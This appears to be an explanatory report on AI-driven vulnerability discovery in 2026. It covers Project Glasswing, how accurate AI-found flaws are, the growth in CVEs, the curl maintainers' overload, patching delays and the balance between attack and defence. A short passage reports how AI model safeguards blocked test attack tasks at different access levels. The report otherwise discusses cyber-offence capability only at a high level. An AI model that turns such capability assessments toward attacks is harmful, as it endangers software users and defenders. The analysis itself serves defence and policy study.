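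Other companies followed within months. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an agent that searches a customer's code for flaws, tests them and proposes fixes. That same month, Google announced CodeMender, which had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI's trusted access and its $1 billion pledge came later.

*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. As with ExploitBench, training data may have inflated the scores, so the experience of open-source maintainers is a useful second measure. Anthropic says maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models, meaning plausible reports of flaws that don't exist, and now receive high-quality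 reports. They still receive many bad ones too, as Anthropic acknowledged in May.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a similar model. Its launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in 15 countries in June.

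Members may use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. They also share what they learn, as far as they can. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected to the terms in May, arguing that no contract should stop a member from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026).

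The restriction exists because attackers can use the same search. In June Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. By October it was ready to give more people access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security teams, and Glasswing's members moved to the least restricted. The lowest level covers defensive work such as analysing flaws and responding to incidents, while the middle one adds authorised test attacks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own trial of 50 attack tasks, the safeguards on its Opus 5.5 model blocked all 50 for users outside the programme, 46 at the lowest level and none at the middle one.

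A defender who relies on such access can also lose it. In June the US Commerce Department required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

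### What Glasswing found

Besides the flaw in FFmpeg, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw would have let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws that together would have let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. It also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed all of these flaws.

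The partners' totals are far larger. In its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. By October, the partners had counted 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

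Outsiders cannot check the figure of 129,000. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public records omit flaws that a partner such as Microsoft finds in its own products and quietly fixes. Anthropic got the number from a survey that only some partners answered, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiplier is somewhat doubtful, because the partners who found the most flaws may have been the most likely to reply. Despite the large number of finds, Anthropic (2026) conceded when it announced a wider defence effort in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

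### How many of the open-source findings are real?

The open-source scans allow a better check, because Anthropic pays six outside security firms to review findings and publishes the results. By 22 May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly always from the outside firms, had examined 1,752 of these 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Mythos had therefore overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

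Anthropic (2026) updated these figures on its public dashboard on 2 November. The number of candidates had risen to 37,966, now including finds by other Claude models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate can't be reliably extended to all 37,966 candidates, which would imply about 36,000 real flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The firms prioritize the findings that look most serious, so the unreviewed ones may be less likely to be real.

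Anthropic also defines a real flaw generously, counting flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, no outsider can normally reach the code. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers, 3,225 (63%) had no outside review, so the 94.2% figure does not cover them.

The sharpest criticism comes from VulnCheck, a flaw-tracking company that has followed Glasswing since April. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received through Anthropic's new scanner. Projects that opt in to this service get findings that no human has reviewed, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains. Of 34 published reports, curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity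 vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. They accepted six of the 25 reports they had decided on, or 24%, which is far below 94.2%.

Curl is only one program, and a heavily examined one, so its results can't settle the matter, and a report that its maintainers rejected as a vulnerability may still describe a genuine bug. But the gap is about what one would expect without human review beforehand and with the maintainer, rather than a firm that Anthropic pays, deciding what counts as a vulnerability. Curl's figure is probably more relevant to a maintainer deciding whether to open the next report.

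VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. Anthropic marks findings as duplicates when two of its own turn out to be the same bug, so the 1,654 findings with that label suggest that the 37,966 candidates contain repeats. VulnCheck took them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but they aren't evidence of that.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. About 1.4% of all disclosed flaws are used in attacks, so one would expect about six. The shortfall is small enough that it could be partly luck, and some of the flaws are too recent for attackers to have used yet. The number would also be low if defenders were finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them, so it doesn't show whether the finds were useless or prevented attacks.

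### What 100,000 disclosures mean

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of CVEs for 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. By either count, the total had more than doubled with nearly seven weeks of the year left. In July, flaws in popular technology products were also on pace to roughly double their 2025 total, according to *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (Claims Journal, 2026). Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in that month's scheduled update, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

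The total number of flaws is a poor measure of danger. It counts a flaw that lets a stranger take over a hospital's servers the same as one that occasionally crashes an image viewer. Attackers have exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws, according to VulnCheck's July figures, reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Disclosure may even mean that the danger is falling, if it comes with a patch that people install. Replying to an alarmed estimate of the year's surge quoted in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026), one reader of the blog argued that the bugs were probably there all along and that people were now closing them faster than ever. But by Anthropic's own count, maintainers had patched only 629 of the flaws it reported.

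VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that are exploited has held steady at 1.4%. Because the number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has also doubled, from roughly 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026. Google's figures are consistent with this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, as well as the kinds of flaw that people find. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that exploitation grew by almost 100%.

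This is hard to reconcile with British officials' statement in early November that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in flaws. The discrepancy may be partly because VulnCheck, and apparently Google, count exploited flaws rather than victims. If a gang breaks into 20 companies through ten flaws instead of five, the number of exploited flaws doubles but the number of victims stays the same. The number of exploited flaws still matters to defenders because it determines how many patches they need to install quickly.

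The total also doesn't show how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. The same method works for flaws. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another, working independently, finds 80. If 40 flaws are on both lists, the second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its 80 are probably about 40% of all the flaws, and the program has about 200. If only four are on both lists, the estimate is 2,000. The CVE list can't be used for this kind of estimate because it doesn't record how often people found the same flaw. Two similar AI models would also tend to find the same flaws, so comparing their lists would make the number remaining look smaller than it is.

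Mozilla's experience shows how much the number of flaws found depends on the model. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with one Claude model, and a stronger one found over ten times as many flaws two Firefox versions later. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in early November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. If he is right, current models may have found most of the flaws they can find in the Linux kernel, but the next model could start another surge.

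The CVE list also omits many flaws. Glasswing's partners reported more verified flaws in four months than the whole world added to the list in ten and a half months. A company that fixes a flaw in its own website or in an unreleased program usually has no reason to request a CVE, because no customers need to install the fix. Software makers may also group several related flaws under one CVE number.

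### How much of the rise is due to AI?

CVE entries often name the finder but rarely record the tools used, so nobody can count AI discoveries directly from them. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's 442 credited CVEs are about 0.5% of the year's total. Most AI-assisted finds must therefore come from other researchers and companies that search code with AI tools, including Glasswing's partners, who are usually credited under their own names.

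A forecast gives a rough check on Bressers's judgement. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, had predicted 66,000 CVEs for the whole of 2026. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that the list passed that total in September. Spread evenly over the year, the forecast implies about 57,000 by 13 November. The actual count was about 43,000 higher, so 43% of the disclosures were in excess of the forecast. Measured against the pace of 2025, the excess is about 58% of disclosures.

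AI's true share could be above or below that range. Researchers now use models to find flaws that they would once have found by hand, and those finds don't show up as a surplus. But disclosures were already growing before 2026 for other reasons. More organisations can issue CVE numbers, for instance, and since 2024 the Linux kernel's developers have given one to almost any fix that might affect security. There is also more software to search, including AI-written code that has its own flaws.

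The timing of recent disclosures supports a large role for AI. Emberson (2026) calculated in *Disclosed CVEs*, for the research group Epoch AI, that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Glasswing began in April, and finders customarily allow up to 90 days for a fix before they publish, so a burst of AI searching that month would produce a jump in disclosures at about this time.

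## Why do so many known vulnerabilities stay open?

AI has made flaws cheap to find, but people still do most of the work of fixing them. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, founder and leader of the file-transfer program curl, cited an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a company application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take $128,000 of engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. Contrast sells security tools and may have picked an unusually bad case, but even at five minutes per finding, the checking would cost nearly 70 times as much as the scan.

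### From a report to an installed fix

Vulnerability reports for commercial products go to the maker's own engineers, whose wages come from sales, while reports for open-source programs go to maintainers who usually aren't paid for this work. The open-source program curl has no owner, though a few of its developers earn a living from support contracts.

Maintainers first have to decide whether a vulnerability report is true. In 2025, curl's security team had seven experienced members, and several of them usually looked at each report, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The review took anywhere from hours to several days, and most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

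The maintainers then judge how severe the flaw is, which influences how fast everyone else responds. Curl has four grades, from low to critical. Its maintainers don't know how people use the program, so they grade each flaw only from curl's point of view, as *a CVE dispute* (2026) explains. A flaw they grade as low could still be serious for a particular bank, which has to work that out for itself.

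Writing the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. AI tools often suggest a fix that is occasionally almost exactly right, but more often a person has to rework it. The maintainers also have to test that the fix doesn't break anything else and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Researchers now run every published curl fix through their models to look for similar flaws, so the maintainers soon hear about any they missed.

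Releasing a fix can take weeks, even when maintainers respond quickly. On 15 September, Anthropic's researchers reported curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. In rare conditions, it could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, but it still came out 29 days after the report, on 14 October. It also fixed 21 less serious flaws (Stenberg, 2026). A rushed release can introduce new mistakes, and each flaw needs a public notice that lists the affected versions.

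Most users are still not safe when a fix is released. Stenberg estimates that curl runs in thirty billion places, including phones, cars and televisions. The makers of those products have to adopt the new version, test it and send it out, and the owners have to install it. Hospitals and companies have to use their own staff time to install it and interrupt their services while they do.

### What Anthropic's dashboard shows

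Anthropic's public dashboard covers the flaws that its models find in open-source software, and it shows how few get through these stages.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

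The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between Anthropic's May and November figures, but the number without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The backlog grew because about 149 flaws were reported each week and only about 23 were patched.

Not all of these 4,458 flaws are open vulnerabilities. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports, so at least 3,006 flaws had a reply but no known fix. But a maintainer may reply by declining to fix the flaw, and some will have answered that it is harmless. Anthropic may also have missed patches released without an announcement. On the other hand, a flaw counts as patched as soon as the maintainer releases a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

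Some flaws remain open because nobody has told the maintainer. By November, the outside firms that Anthropic pays had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through this process. Some of the other 4,147 had already been reported by someone else, but Anthropic says it and the firms have confirmed many others that they lack the capacity to report.

Anthropic has also added to the maintainers' load by reporting some bugs more than once. In November it lowered its total of reported flaws because many duplicated its other findings, according to its notes on the dashboard. Some maintainers had presumably spent time working out that two reports described the same bug.

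### Schneier's doubts, and the explanations

In June, about two weeks after the first figures came out, Schneier called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). He thought there was something "fishy" about the data, and he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The same month, VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories, but its public ledger of findings showed only 27 fixed flaws.

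The discrepancy probably arises because Anthropic names a flaw in the ledger only when its disclosure window closes, typically about 45 days after the patch, while a maintainer can publish an advisory well before then. The ledger partly addresses Schneier's complaint about secrecy. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full details. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered them. Until then, an outsider can't tell whether an entry describes a serious flaw or a trivial one.

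In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, it had not counted some unannounced patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had said they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The 90-day explanation has since become less convincing. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws, or 61%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Removing duplicates from the May total would lower this figure, but probably not enough to make the explanation convincing.

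Overload fits the evidence better. Anthropic says businesses using another of its tools patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but they were fixing their own code with their own staff, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this average can only include flaws that have been patched, and counting the time that others have been waiting would make it longer.

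One reader of Schneier's blog suggested that developers had known about nearly all of these flaws and left them alone because they didn't matter. Anthropic's figures can't confirm or rule this out, because they don't record why a maintainer hasn't fixed a flaw. Curl's records are more useful because its maintainers publish their verdicts.

### A year of reports at curl

In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four security reports a week, and many were worthless. A typical worthless report described a dangerous function that did not exist and included a made-up crash log. Someone on the team still had to read it carefully to be sure it was false. Curl was paying rewards for real flaws, which gave strangers a reason to submit whatever a language model produced. Stenberg ended the rewards on 1 February 2026.

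Stenberg writes that by the spring, invented reports had almost disappeared and accurate ones were arriving in much larger numbers. Every recent report shows signs of AI use. For several days in October, about ten reports arrived per day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took only three hours to assess, ten a day would keep nearly four people busy full time, not counting the time needed to write fixes.

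Better reports have not made assessment easier. A maintainer can reject a false report on finding that the function it names doesn't exist, but a detailed and mostly correct report needs careful study. AI models are good at finding code that misbehaves but weak at assessing whether an attacker could benefit. For much of 2026, about 43% of curl's security reports described ordinary bugs. But the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities by November, so it could not safely ignore the many reports it received.

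The largest single delivery came on 5 November, when Anthropic's scanner sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Another 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the hole it warned about.

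The confirmed share is therefore 11%, which Stenberg says is below the average for the vulnerability reports curl received in 2026. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so a few more reports might have qualified a year earlier. The result gives some support to the theory that many unpatched findings don't matter much. But Anthropic's researchers had also found the serious September flaw, and nobody could have known which report mattered without reading them all.

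By 18 November the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 genuine problems in the batch. Good maintainers can evidently work through a batch like this in two weeks if they set aside other work. Stenberg doubts that they can keep doing so. In October he wrote that all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded.

Earlier in the year, curl's maintainers had tried taking a break by refusing all vulnerability reports throughout July. When it ended, Stenberg knew of no harm, though someone might have exploited a flaw without it coming to light by then. Paying customers kept their support throughout, so companies worried about the pause had a good reason to buy a contract, but none did. Curl's commercial users either weren't worried or expected the maintainers to keep working for free.

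### Faster patches, and who has to install them

Large software makers can hire more people, and they have sped up. A Microsoft update with 167 fixes was close to a record in the spring, but the July update had 622. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, announced a two-week cycle for its kernel updates in September. It aims to give customers a safe workaround to use until the patch arrives, such as a change of settings, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). It also promises to tell customers when no safe workaround exists.

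All this creates more work for the people who install updates. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help, but few organisations can do the same. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people in software security, the most common reason for delaying fixes was fear of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%), according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Among teams with someone responsible for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. Teams with that role may also have more money, so the role may not explain the whole difference.

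Fear that an update will break something is reasonable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of stopping a hospital's booking system, which would cost £200,000, and five days of testing would cut that chance to 0.2%. Testing then saves £3,600 on average. Suppose also that a break-in would cost £2 million. If the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw is 0.01% a day, waiting five days costs £1,000 on average, so the hospital should test first. If criminals are already using the flaw and the chance is 0.1% a day, waiting costs £10,000 on average, so the hospital should install the update at once.

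Attackers use only about 1.4% of disclosed flaws, so administrators are usually right to test an update before installing it. But it is hard to know which flaws attackers will use. Administrators who become more afraid of AI-enabled attacks will test less, and some updates will break things as a result.

### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

Several large systems failed within six days in November 2026, and many people blamed rushed security fixes. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists the failures, and *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) gives several of the official explanations.

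| Outage | Date | Public explanation | Link to a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | 12 November | Maintenance or a technical change, in officials' general account | Not established |
| US flights, halted by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | New fibre-optic cable flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system | None shown; this was an equipment upgrade |
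| JPMorgan Chase and other banks | 16 November | Chase blamed a "software bug" | Second-hand reports only |
| United Airlines | 16 November | A technology issue | Not established |
| Apple online services | 17 November | An internal update | Possible, but Apple did not give the update's purpose |
| Classified NSA network | 17 November | Maintenance or a technical change, in officials' general account | Second-hand reports only |

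*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes the most direct claim, that banks and the NSA reportedly tied outages to hurried fixes for flaws AI had found. The public statements are vaguer. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the failures were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes", which covers far more than security patches. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said each had a different cause.

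Vasant Dhar of New York University told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages beyond saying that patches had caused them, which seems a fair summary of the evidence. The theory is plausible, and former security officials also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). But none of the public explanations names a particular security patch, and the FAA failure, the most disruptive of the six, came from replacing old cable. Large systems also failed occasionally before AI was finding flaws, so a bad week could be partly coincidence.

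### Why secrecy protects less than it did

Moving slowly was safer when a flaw could stay secret until most users had installed the fix. This period of secrecy, called an embargo, normally lasts until about 45 days after the patch comes out.

As with the booking program, attackers can learn from a published patch where to look. In open-source projects the clues can appear even earlier, because developers often discuss and merge changes in public before a release. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits. An agent can read every code change and guess which flaw, if any, it repairs. That used to take an expert, and few changes were worth the effort.

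Other people may also find the flaw on their own during the embargo. If each person searching the program has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five searchers (1 − 0.9⁵) and 96% with thirty. Searchers who use similar models are even more likely to find what the first one found. Curl's maintainers now often receive reports of the same flaw from several people, and an attacker with the same tools could find it too.

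Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and have kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team had rated over 90% of reports below high severity. He hopes that outsiders will help check reports and improve fixes, but admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit flaws at users' expense.

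The policy is a sensible compromise for a team that can't keep up, but it depends on grading each flaw correctly and separately. Attackers can combine several small flaws into a serious attack, as Mythos did in the Linux kernel. A public list of minor flaws that stay open for weeks until the next release would make this somewhat easier.

### Equipment that cannot be patched

Some devices will never get a fix. Their makers may have gone out of business, stopped supporting the model, or built it with no way to receive updates. A regulator may have approved only one version of the software, so any change would need new approval. Other machines control a process that the owner can't safely stop to install an update. Stenberg's list of things that run curl includes light bulbs, ovens, heat pumps and medical devices, and few people would think to check them for updates.

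Even on an ordinary Windows computer, it can be unclear who should patch a vulnerability. A large American power company's security scanner flagged an old copy of curl's code, and staff asked Stenberg's team to update it. The team could not help because another application had installed the file, and only whoever built that copy could replace it without risking a crash. The company first had to find out which application had installed it.

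Customers who can't move to a new version can sometimes buy fixes for the old one. In September Stenberg prepared three old curl releases with more than 100 security fixes between them, available only to paying customers, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The owner of a device with no update mechanism can only keep it away from attackers, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet, or replace it. Replacement has its own risks when old and new equipment share a network, as the FAA found with its fibre-optic cable.

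## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

AI has helped makers of the most widely used software find and fix more flaws, but there is little sign so far that this has prevented attacks. Thomas Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) estimates that firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, while attackers exploited about as many flaws in those firms' software as before. In theory, a better tool for finding flaws helps attackers first, and helps defenders later if they fix most of the flaws they find.

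### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders at a given level of technology and spending. The idea comes from military studies, where one common measure is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to win. If a country needs a $3 million army to beat a neighbour that spent $1 million on defence, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. A $6 million army might lose to a $2 million defence if the neighbour's second million closes the last gap in its border wall.

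The balance between attack and defence varies from one cyber operation to another. Rebecca Slayton argues in work published by Harvard's Belfer Center that it only makes sense to speak of a balance for a specific operation with a specific goal and specific adversaries. A thief who tries leaked passwords at thousands of small firms faces different odds from a spy who wants one ministry's files, and AI may help one of them much more than the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for choosing research projects, but someone deciding how much to spend, and when, needs to know whether extra effort on both sides will make attacks easier or harder.

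### A program with 100 flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, an attacker who finds a flaw benefits only if the program's maker has not found it too. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search it at random. If each side finds 10, the maker will on average have found one of the attacker's 10, leaving the attacker with nine. If each finds 50, the attacker is left with 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is left with nine again, and if each finds all 100, with none. In general, an attacker who finds *A* flaws out of *N*, against a maker who finds *D*, is left with an average of *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

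If an attacker and a software maker search equally hard for flaws, more searching by both helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the maker after that. This is because the two rarely find the same flaws early on, but the maker eventually finds nearly all of them. A better AI model has the same effect as more searching by both sides, so it could help attackers first and defenders later.

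The pattern holds when Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that later flaws are harder to find or that both sides can find the same flaws. But their model treats a flaw as harmless once the maker has found it, and in practice someone still has to fix it. If the maker fixed only 40% of the flaws it found, attackers could still exploit the other 60%.

| Flaws each side finds | Left to the attacker if the maker fixes all its finds | Left to the attacker if the maker fixes 40% |
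|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

When repair is slow, the attacker gains from every increase in effort. In this example, the balance shifts towards the maker only if it fixes more than half of the flaws it finds. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, although some of the rest were recent or harmless.

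An attacker may also need only one flaw that the maker doesn't know about. If the maker has found 50 of the 100, the attacker has to find two, on average, to get one that the maker has missed. If the maker has found 90, the attacker has to find 10, and if the maker has found 99, the attacker has to find 100. Finding half the flaws is therefore worth much less than half as much as finding all of them, because the maker's first 50 finds only double the attacker's work, while the next 40 multiply it by five.

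In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders rarely find the same flaws as attackers, so searching for flaws does little good. His argument holds in the model when both sides make little effort. AI may weaken it, because people using similar AI models tend to find the same flaws. If the maker's 50 finds include 80% of the attacker's 50, the attacker is left with 10 zero-days, instead of 25 with a 50% overlap. This overlap makes it harder for curl's maintainers to keep a flaw secret, but it also helps a maker that searches first and fixes flaws quickly.

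Defenders gain in the long run only if they can cover nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, since its interceptors would get in each other's way, and they expect larger salvos on both sides to help the attacker. A hospital with thousands of devices, some of which nobody can patch, may be more like the warship than like a browser maker. The model also leaves out attacks that need no undiscovered flaw, such as those that use weak passwords or deceptive emails, yet criminals using AI have so far relied mostly on familiar weaknesses.

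### What defenders have on their side

The maker of a commercial program has its source code, while an outsider usually has to work from the compiled program, which is harder for both people and AI models to understand. Defenders don't have this advantage with open-source software, since anyone can read the code, and it may be shrinking for other software as models get better at analyzing compiled programs.

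Early access to a model lets the maker search harder for flaws before attackers can. In the invented program, suppose the attacker still finds 10 flaws while the maker goes from finding 10 to finding 90. The attacker's zero-days fall from nine to one. If the attacker later gets the same model and finds 50 flaws, it has five zero-days. It would have had 25 if the maker had found only 50 flaws. A head start therefore helps little unless the maker uses it to search thoroughly and fixes the flaws before it ends.

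Software makers can also search a program for flaws before they release it, when attackers cannot reach it and no customer needs to install a patch. Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite at this stage in 2024. Checking before release avoids most of the delays that keep known flaws open, so it is perhaps the most valuable of these advantages, although it does not protect the billions of copies of older software already in use.

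Some defenders also believe they can find every flaw. After Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, the browser's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called such defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This gives Holley's view some support because it suggests the model was finding familiar kinds of mistakes faster, rather than uncovering endless new kinds.

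Programmers keep adding flaws, however. Suppose they add five a month and the maker finds and fixes 10% of the remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at about 50, because at that level the maker also removes five a month. If AI doubles the maker's rate to 20%, the number falls to about 25 and stays there. AI-assisted programming could cancel this improvement by adding flaws faster.

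Schneier agreed with Mozilla that AI favours defenders, assuming they can fix flaws and get the patches to users quickly (Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026)). A reader replied that the post made them realise they hadn't bothered to update their own copy of Firefox. Browsers are close to the best case for defenders, because one organisation writes the code and can send updates straight to most users.

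### What attackers have on theirs

An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to protect them all. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). AI makes attempts cheaper, so attackers can make more of them.

Extra barriers can offset this. If an intruder must get past three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. A fourth barrier makes it one in 10,000, so the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same result. Because each new barrier multiplies the attempts needed, adding barriers favours the defender if they are cheap and fail independently. In real networks they often fail together, for example when one stolen administrator's password opens several of them.

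Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. In August 2026, Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, told a conference that more flaws were awaiting repair than ever before (E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*). US and British officials there expected a "rocky" period lasting several years.

An attacker whose exploit fails can also usually try another, whereas a faulty patch may take down a hospital's booking system, so defenders have to test patches first. Bengio and colleagues count this need for quality assurance among the reasons that AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence is uncertain. Mistakes are riskier for spies and extortionists who need to stay hidden, because a clumsy exploit that crashes a machine may alert defenders.

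All of these comparisons assume that defenders make an effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations with old technology and small security budgets, points out that attackers who invest will beat defenders who don't. AI could give defenders the advantage at large software makers while giving attackers the advantage against everyone else.

### Attackers first, defenders perhaps later

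The National Academies experts expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because attackers' work is easier to speed up. One model can look for a flaw, write the exploit and compose a deceptive email in quick succession. Defenders have to work out which alerts are real, coordinate several teams and install fixes without stopping the service, and they spend much of that time waiting for people.

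Suppose an attack and a repair each take ten days. If AI makes nine days of the attack ten times faster, the attack takes 1.9 days. Suppose AI can speed up only three days of the repair by the same factor, because the rest goes on tests, approvals and waiting for a Sunday when the system can be stopped. The repair then takes 7.3 days. The attack is now about five times faster, and the repair 1.4 times faster. Even a model that worked instantly could not get the repair below seven days, so defenders would gain more from shortening the other steps than from buying a faster model.

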